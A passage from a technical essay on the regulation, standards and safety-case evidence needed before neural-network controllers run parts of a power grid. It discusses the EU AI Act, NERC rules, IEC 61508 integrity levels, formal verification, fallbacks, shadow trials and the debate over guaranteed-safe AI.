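The Act also doesn't require an outside body to check the evidence for infrastructure systems. Among the sensitive uses it lists, only biometric systems can need a conformity assessment by an independent organisation. For infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. National authorities can inspect it later, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. These rules give providers a legal incentive to be careful, but they don't amount to certification, in which a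 body with the authority to do so formally accepts the system.

Cooling equipment may come under the law on machinery instead. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Binding rules for the North American grid

In the United States, the most relevant binding rules are the reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes. Companies on the high-voltage grid must follow these standards once the energy regulator FERC has approved them. The standards apply to the results of operation, regardless of who or what made the decisions, and do not mention neural networks.

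The strictest limits in these standards are those whose violation could cause instability or a chain of outages. The transmission grid's operator may not exceed such a limit for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes, and must also make sure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes could therefore make up to six decisions in a row that exceed a limit before the operator broke the rule on time. A worst-case guarantee would be stricter because it would rule out even one such decision, but it would cover only the declared input domain. The rule also applies outside that domain, for example during a storm that the domain doesn't include.

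NERC's cybersecurity standards could also apply. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and a wrong dispatch decision could do that. Operators must control access to these computers and manage changes to them, which would presumably include replacing a network's weights.

A 2024 NERC white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time operations treats these tools mainly as support for human operators. The paper is not binding, and an operator that follows it still breaks the rules if it exceeds a limit for too long.

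### Voluntary guidance from security agencies

CISA and its partners give the most detailed guidance for operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The guidance is explicitly voluntary. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

They advise operators to "limit active control" of infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop. They worry mainly that a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI system does change how equipment runs, they recommend thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring in a person when something looks wrong. Operators should also decide in advance when to return to a system without AI. They should test first on separate equipment, then on realistic copies of the system that include real hardware, and only then in production.

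A person could approve every decision in five-minute dispatch, but it would be tedious. At one minute per decision, it would take almost five hours each day. The agencies warn that people come to rely on automation and lose the skills they need when it fails. People are more useful for spotting situations the designers didn't foresee, such as a flood near a substation, than for checking arithmetic that a solver can do faster.

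In their guidance, CISA and its partners treat limits mainly as thresholds to monitor. They tell operators to establish safe operating bounds for their devices and to understand the states in which an AI system can give wrong results. A verifier provides similar information when it returns the demand that causes the worst overload. But the agencies don't ask for formal proof. To find failures, they suggest testing, monitoring and having security experts try to break the system.

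The agencies also recommend updating models regularly with new data, which would make proofs harder to use because a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. Operators who rely on proofs would need to rerun the verifier after each update. For networks like those of Giraud and colleagues, that takes minutes per type of limit, so the computing time is manageable. Getting access to the trained weights, which exact verification requires, may be a bigger obstacle. The agencies advise buyers to ask vendors where a model runs, what software it contains and how to switch it off, but their advice doesn't include asking for the weights.

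They also prefer designs in which data flows out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. This suits forecasting, because the system only needs to receive data. A controller also has to send decisions back, and an attacker could use that connection. One possible safeguard, based on the local check in Google's data centres, is to accept only settings that meet a fixed list of limits stored on site.

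The agencies note that most international AI standards were written for ordinary office and internet systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They are less definite about smaller predictive models, such as dispatch networks, but warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

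### A planned profile from NIST

The US standards institute NIST comes closer to asking for proof. Its general framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, and in April 2026 it announced a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists examples of AI systems with features that would make them more trustworthy. One combines neural networks with physics and logic to predict and maintain stability, with "verifiable performance guarantees". Another monitors a plant and watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity", much like a monitor that reports when demand has left the input domain.

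They also say that the profile will cover deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always gives the same output. A trained dispatch network usually meets this requirement, apart from rounding, but it can still be wrong. If it overloads the line for a given input, it will do so every time it receives that input. A fail-safe design would therefore matter more than determinism.

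The note is only a plan and a request for comments. Sheh and Stanley don't define a verifiable guarantee, say whether it must hold for every input or only with high probability, or say who should check it. If the finished profile covers these points, buyers could write them into contracts, making them binding on suppliers even though the profile is voluntary.

### Integrity levels

Functional safety standards are older than any of this guidance and much more specific about failure. The main one is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as disconnecting a line if the flow stays above 60 MW. The standard isn't binding by itself, but laws, regulators and contracts often refer to it or to industry-specific versions of it.

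Engineers first work out how much the function has to reduce the risk, and this determines its safety integrity level (SIL). Each level has a target range for dangerous failures:

| Level | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
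| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A "demand" here is an occasion when the safety function must act. Suppose the line would be overloaded once every ten years, and a SIL 2 device disconnects it when that happens. The device fails at most once in 100 demands, so it fails to disconnect an overloaded line at most once in 1,000 years on average.

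If a neural network alone had to keep the flow within the limit, it would be in continuous use, and the last column would apply. Even SIL 1 allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At 12 decisions an hour, that is one dangerous decision in 1.2 million. The 5,000 clean tests from the section on testing support an upper bound of 0.0072 failures an hour, which is 720 times the SIL 1 limit.

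It is usually easier to leave the safety function to a separate, simple device and treat the network as ordinary control. The network could then be wrong occasionally without causing an accident. IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, is built around this separation. It lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a control system that doesn't itself meet the safety standard.

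The controller still has to be reasonably good, because the protection depends on how rarely the protective device has to act. A controller with a failure rate of 0.06% would overload the line about 63 times a year. If the device failed in 1% of cases, an overload would get past it about every year and a half, instead of once in 1,000 years. The device would also act far more than once a year, so the targets per demand would no longer apply. Each time the device worked, it would disconnect the line, so consumers who depended on the cheap generator could lose power.

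The failure rates in the table are mainly useful for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software fails the same way every time under the same conditions, so IEC 61508 sets out development methods for it, with stricter recommendations at higher SILs. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof, one of these methods, for verifying software at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. It also advises against one narrow use of artificial intelligence, correcting faults, at SIL 2 and above. There is no corresponding list of approved methods for trained networks, and many of the methods recommended for software, such as code review, make little sense for a table of weights.

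### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers information but sets no requirements. It classifies a system by what the AI does and by how well existing methods can assure its safety.

The highest usage level is for AI that is part of the safety function and can make decisions during operation. At the lowest level, the AI has no part in the safety function and can't affect it, because the designers have separated the two. In the two-generator grid, a network would be at the highest level if it alone kept the line within 60 MW. If an independent device enforced the limit, the network would be near the lowest level, provided that it couldn't disable the device or give it false data. A network that supplies the device with its limit wouldn't meet this condition, because it might report a capacity of 60 MW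 after a storm has reduced the line's capacity to 40 MW.

The other scale has three classes. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to assure the AI technology. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and find other methods to establish them. In Class III, engineers can't do this. A DC dispatch network whose worst violation a verifier can compute seems a good candidate for Class II, since the property is clear and the method exists. A large AC network with a proved voltage bound of 0.35 pu is a weaker candidate, because the available method gives a bound too loose to establish the property.

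TR 5469 also describes designs in which a supervising function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The safety layers discussed earlier use the same idea, so TR 5469 comes closest among the standards to naming constraint satisfaction. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and a grid operator would have to follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract required it.

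### Aviation

Aviation has gone further than most sectors in working out how an authority could approve a trained network. The EU's AI Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the existing approval system. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published detailed, non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists people or works together with them. Under the guidance, a developer has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that performance on the data carries over to the rest of those conditions. The developer also has to show that small changes in the input don't cause unacceptable changes in the output. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to do this, and studied them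 in a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The guidance covers networks that finish learning before approval and leaves reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for later, so a controller trained that way would have no settled route to approval even in aviation.

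## What evidence would justify handing over control?

Current rules leave operators to decide how much evidence is enough before a neural network runs part of a power grid. Operators can give their reasons in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The case no longer applies if the use or the environment changes.

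### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the controller never overloads the line", and splits it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. It also includes an argument that the broad claim is true if all the smaller ones are. In the two-generator grid, one small claim might be that the network never sends more than 60.83 MW, with the verifier's result as evidence. Another might be that the line can carry that much. This second claim is false until the operator adds a margin.

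A defeater is anything that would weaken or refute a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which could undermine the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers can refute a defeater, change the system so that the defeater matters less, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they hope, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks them to search for defeaters and record each one. *Defeater Cards* lists 16 details to record, including who raised the defeater, what risk remains after the fix, and what would reopen the question.

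Hawkins and colleagues divide safety assurance for machine-learning components into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Verification has to be independent of development. Their guidance is mainly for networks trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, including dispatch networks that imitate a solver. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this guidance to controllers trained by reward.

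### Limits and input domain

A safety case for the slightly wrong network from the section on verification could begin by listing limits and naming someone who vouches for each. The line's owner vouches that the line can carry 60 MW when all three circuits are in service and the air is below a stated temperature. The power station's owner vouches that the expensive generator can add 10 MW per five-minute step.

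The list keeps the engineers from proving the wrong thing, but it doesn't help if the owner's figure is wrong or if everyone has forgotten a limit, such as the lowest allowed voltage. In their method, Hawkins and colleagues assume that these requirements are correct and leave the evidence for them to a safety case for the whole system, so the grid operator needs that safety case too.

The engineers then declare the input domain, in which demand is between 40 and 120 MW and rises by at most 10 MW per step, all three circuits work, the air is below the stated temperature, and nothing else feeds power into the line. This prevents the operator from relying on the network in unchecked conditions, provided someone notices when they arise. A monitor can compare demand, temperature and circuit status with the declared values at every step. It may not detect a new solar farm next to the cheap generator,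 so the staff who approve new connections have to report it.

### The proof and the margin

For every demand in this domain, the verifier has proved that the network sends at most 60.83 MW, an overload of 0.83 MW. The operator can subtract 1 MW from each of the network's outputs and have the expensive generator produce 1 MW more. This lowers the bound to 59.83 MW without retraining and costs 30 an hour. The expensive generator then produces

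$$p_2 = 1 + 0.97\,\max(0,\, d - 59),$$

so a 10 MW rise in demand requires at most 9.7 MW more from it, which it can deliver in one step.

The proof is meant to rule out bad decisions at every demand in the domain, but a bug in the verifier could make it wrong. A second, independently written verifier would make an undetected bug less likely. The proof also doesn't show that the control room is running the verified weights. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, notes that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. To check this, the control software could compare a digital fingerprint of its weights file with that of the verified file each time it starts.

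Suppose a reviewer now raises the defeater that the demand meter can be wrong by 3 MW. This error raises the worst flow after the subtraction only to 59.92 MW, so the claim about the line still holds. But the operator has to keep 3 MW in reserve elsewhere or accept a possible shortfall as a remaining risk.

### The safety layer and the fallback

A clamp between the network and the generators caps the cheap generator's output at the line's current limit. It covers failures that the proof doesn't, such as corrupted weights, while the proof covers the case where someone has switched off the clamp. Neither helps if a circuit fails and the controller isn't notified.

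If the monitor detects that the grid has left the domain, a fallback takes over, which here can be the conventional rule $p_1 = \min(d, K)$, where $K$ is the present limit. Suppose a circuit fails when demand is 100 MW, leaving the line carrying 59.2 MW when it can now carry only 40 MW. The controller won't act until its next decision, up to five minutes later. Until then, the line has to withstand the overload, or a protective relay has to disconnect it.

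If the line stays connected, the fallback then cuts the cheap generator to 40 MW. The expensive one can rise only from 40.8 to 50.8 MW, which leaves 9.2 MW of demand unserved for one step. To avoid this, the expensive generator would have to produce more before the fault, which costs more. If the operator doesn't want to pay for that, the possible shortfall belongs on the list of accepted risks.

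### Tests of what nobody can prove

Tests and past records have to support the claims that the switch to the fallback works on the real equipment and that demand never rises faster than 10 MW per step, because a proof about the network can't establish either. For example, 3,000 independent trials of the switch without a failure put its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the grid leaves the domain ten times a year, the switch then fails at most once a century on average. This estimate holds only if real faults resemble the tested ones.

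A worked example by Imrie and colleagues shows how much the choice of tests matters. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. A separate verification team, whose test plan the developers hadn't seen, got similar results in 500 random trials. When the team ran 250 more trials that started close to the obstacle, the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps and the success rate fell to 57.6%. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

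Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate of about 58%, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission took fewer than 20.

### A trial without control

Before the network controls anything, it can run as what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, receiving live measurements and calculating decisions while the existing system runs the grid. A year of this gives 105,120 decisions to compare. It can expose problems that don't appear in simulation, such as measurements that arrive late or a line flow that doesn't match the cheap generator's output.

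The trial is likely to miss rare events. An event that happens once in ten years on average has a 90% chance of not occurring during a one-year trial. The network's decisions also aren't carried out, so the trial doesn't test their consequences. A shadow controller for the battery in the section on safety over time could propose selling the reserve every day without the battery ever being empty during a shortage.

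In the next stage, staff see the network's recommendations and decide whether to follow them, as Google's staff did when the company first used neural networks for data-centre cooling. This tests whether the advice is usable, but people who approve 288 plans a day may stop reading them. The operator could then let the controller act on its own within a narrow band, say 5 MW either side of the conventional plan, and widen the band as its operating record grows. Only this stage tests how the controller performs under conditions created by its own decisions.

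### When approval lapses

Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Rerunning the verifier on a network this small takes moments, but repeating the trial takes much longer. For the two-generator controller, these changes would end the approval:

| Change | What no longer holds | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The 60.83 MW bound and the trial record | Rerun the verifier, then the trial |
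| A solar farm on the line | The flow equals the cheap generator's output | Correct the equations and verify again |
| A lower line rating | The 60 MW limit | Lower the clamp and use the fallback until re-approval |
| New fallback software | The 0.1% bound on switching failures | Repeat the switching tests |

Levy and Perl point out that if the target failure rate is fixed and public, a repeat test either confirms the original certificate or overturns it. Otherwise, a developer could quietly relax the target after a poor result.

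Re-approval after known changes doesn't catch gradual ones, such as a slowly drifting meter. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) therefore recommends continually comparing the risk in operation with the approved level. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and that crossing the threshold means a particular claim in the safety case is false.

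The clamp is a useful indicator. Inside the domain, the network's output after the subtraction never exceeds 59.83 MW, so if the clamp ever has to hold it at 60 MW, something in the safety case is wrong, and the operator learns this before the line is overloaded. But a claim can be false while every indicator looks normal. For example, the clamp would stay idle if the line's true capacity had dropped to 55 MW. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response can range from increasing the safety margin to taking the system out of service.

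### Proofs against a world model

Researchers disagree about how much of a safety case should be proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI needs a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can audit. In the two-generator grid, the world model consists of the power equations and the state of the circuits, and the specification includes the 60 MW limit.

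They argue that tests alone can't support strong claims about conditions that differ from those tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that AI could run power grids more efficiently if it came with a proof of safety. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants running in reserve and waste renewable power. In the UK, National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing. Under Dalrymple's proposal, a separate program would check the proof before deployment, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. Monitors would then check that conditions still matched the model.

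Critics reply that this leaves the hardest part undone. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

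Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a model makes those beliefs explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million and a year of five-minute decisions, the formula gives 90%. It resolves the objection in principle, but it also shows how accurate the model has to be.

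A power line is much easier to model than the critics' hardest examples, such as predicting whether a DNA sequence could harm people, and engineers already rely on grid equations for conventional dispatch. The dispatch networks in the exact checks had only 150 hidden units, far fewer than the networks with billions of weights that Hatfield-Dodds considers too large to verify. A small margin can cover the rounding that Hatfield-Dodds warns can invalidate proofs.

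The specification for a grid controller can also be wrong. *Automated Synthesis of Verified Neural Network Controllers from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (O'Quinn and Taylor, 2025) describes a method that turns formal requirements about what must always or eventually happen into a verified network. If the requirement allowed 60 MW on a line that could carry only 40 MW, the network could meet the requirement and still overload the line.

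The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme partly to demonstrate safety guarantees on real physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme changed direction because general AI models had improved faster than expected, which reduced the need for specialised ones. Ammann reports that £18 million moved from developing specialised models to tools for writing and checking proofs.

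According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann's plan still lists energy dispatch as a possible application and describes certifying a main controller, monitor and backup controller as one system. ARIA's change of course makes it less likely that the programme will settle the argument with a working example, though failed proofs on power grids were not the reason for the change.

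### Protection and monitoring

An operator could instead rely on conventional protection equipment and close monitoring. A relay measures the actual flow, so it works whether the overload comes from a neural network, a typing error or a storm. It doesn't require a proof about the network or a model of the rest of the grid. Hawkins and colleagues give this approach some support when they say that a backup with no learned parts can reduce the burden of proof on a learned component.

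But a relay protects the line by disconnecting it. At a demand of 100 MW, that removes about 59 MW of supply, and the expensive generator needs six steps, or half an hour, to replace it. On a larger grid, the power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. A controller that runs many generators can also cause several overloads at once, whereas equipment faults more often happen one at a time. Relays also can't prevent shortages, such as when a battery's reserve has already been sold.

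Protection and monitoring may be enough for a controller that can trip at most one line, if consumers can tolerate the interruption. A controller for a whole region needs stronger evidence that it will rarely trigger the protective relays. It still needs the relays, because a proof about the neural network can't protect the grid when a circuit fails between two of the controller's decisions.

### A fast conventional optimiser

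The network may also be unnecessary. For the two-generator grid, the formula $p_1 = \min(d, 60)$ is cheaper and safer than the network, and anyone can check it. Larger grids need an optimiser, but modern ones are easily fast enough for an operator who dispatches every five minutes. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports times for two solvers on standard test grids. Both took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds with 793 buses and between one and three seconds with around 1,900.

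An optimiser has the limits built into the problem it solves, and it reports when it can't find a solution. *ExaModelsPower.jl* (2025) describes one optimiser, Ipopt, as reliable at finding an AC dispatch plan that no small change would improve. If an optimiser replaced the neural network, the safety case would no longer need a proof about the neural network, but it would still need correct limits, accurate equations, a fallback and a trial.

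The best argument for using a neural network is that operators need more than one plan. Solving 10,000 scenarios on the 793-bus grid takes 38 minutes on one processor, at 0.23 seconds each, while a network can evaluate them in seconds. Planning for possible outages also makes the problem much larger. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) applies graphics processors to this larger problem.

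However, a network doesn't need control to screen thousands of scenarios. It can pick out the worrying ones and leave the final plan to a solver. Its mistakes then matter less, though it could still miss a dangerous scenario. In the home-battery study, the optimiser was slower than the network but needed only seconds of each hour, and its costs were lower. Speed alone would not justify using the network there, unless the household's hardware couldn't run the optimiser.

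Handing control to a network is easier to justify when decisions must be made within milliseconds, or when nobody has equations accurate enough for an optimiser, as can happen in cooling. Without such equations, a verifier also lacks an adequate world model. The safety case then has to rely on fixed limits for each pump and fan, a long trial, and a building that warms slowly enough for someone to step in.
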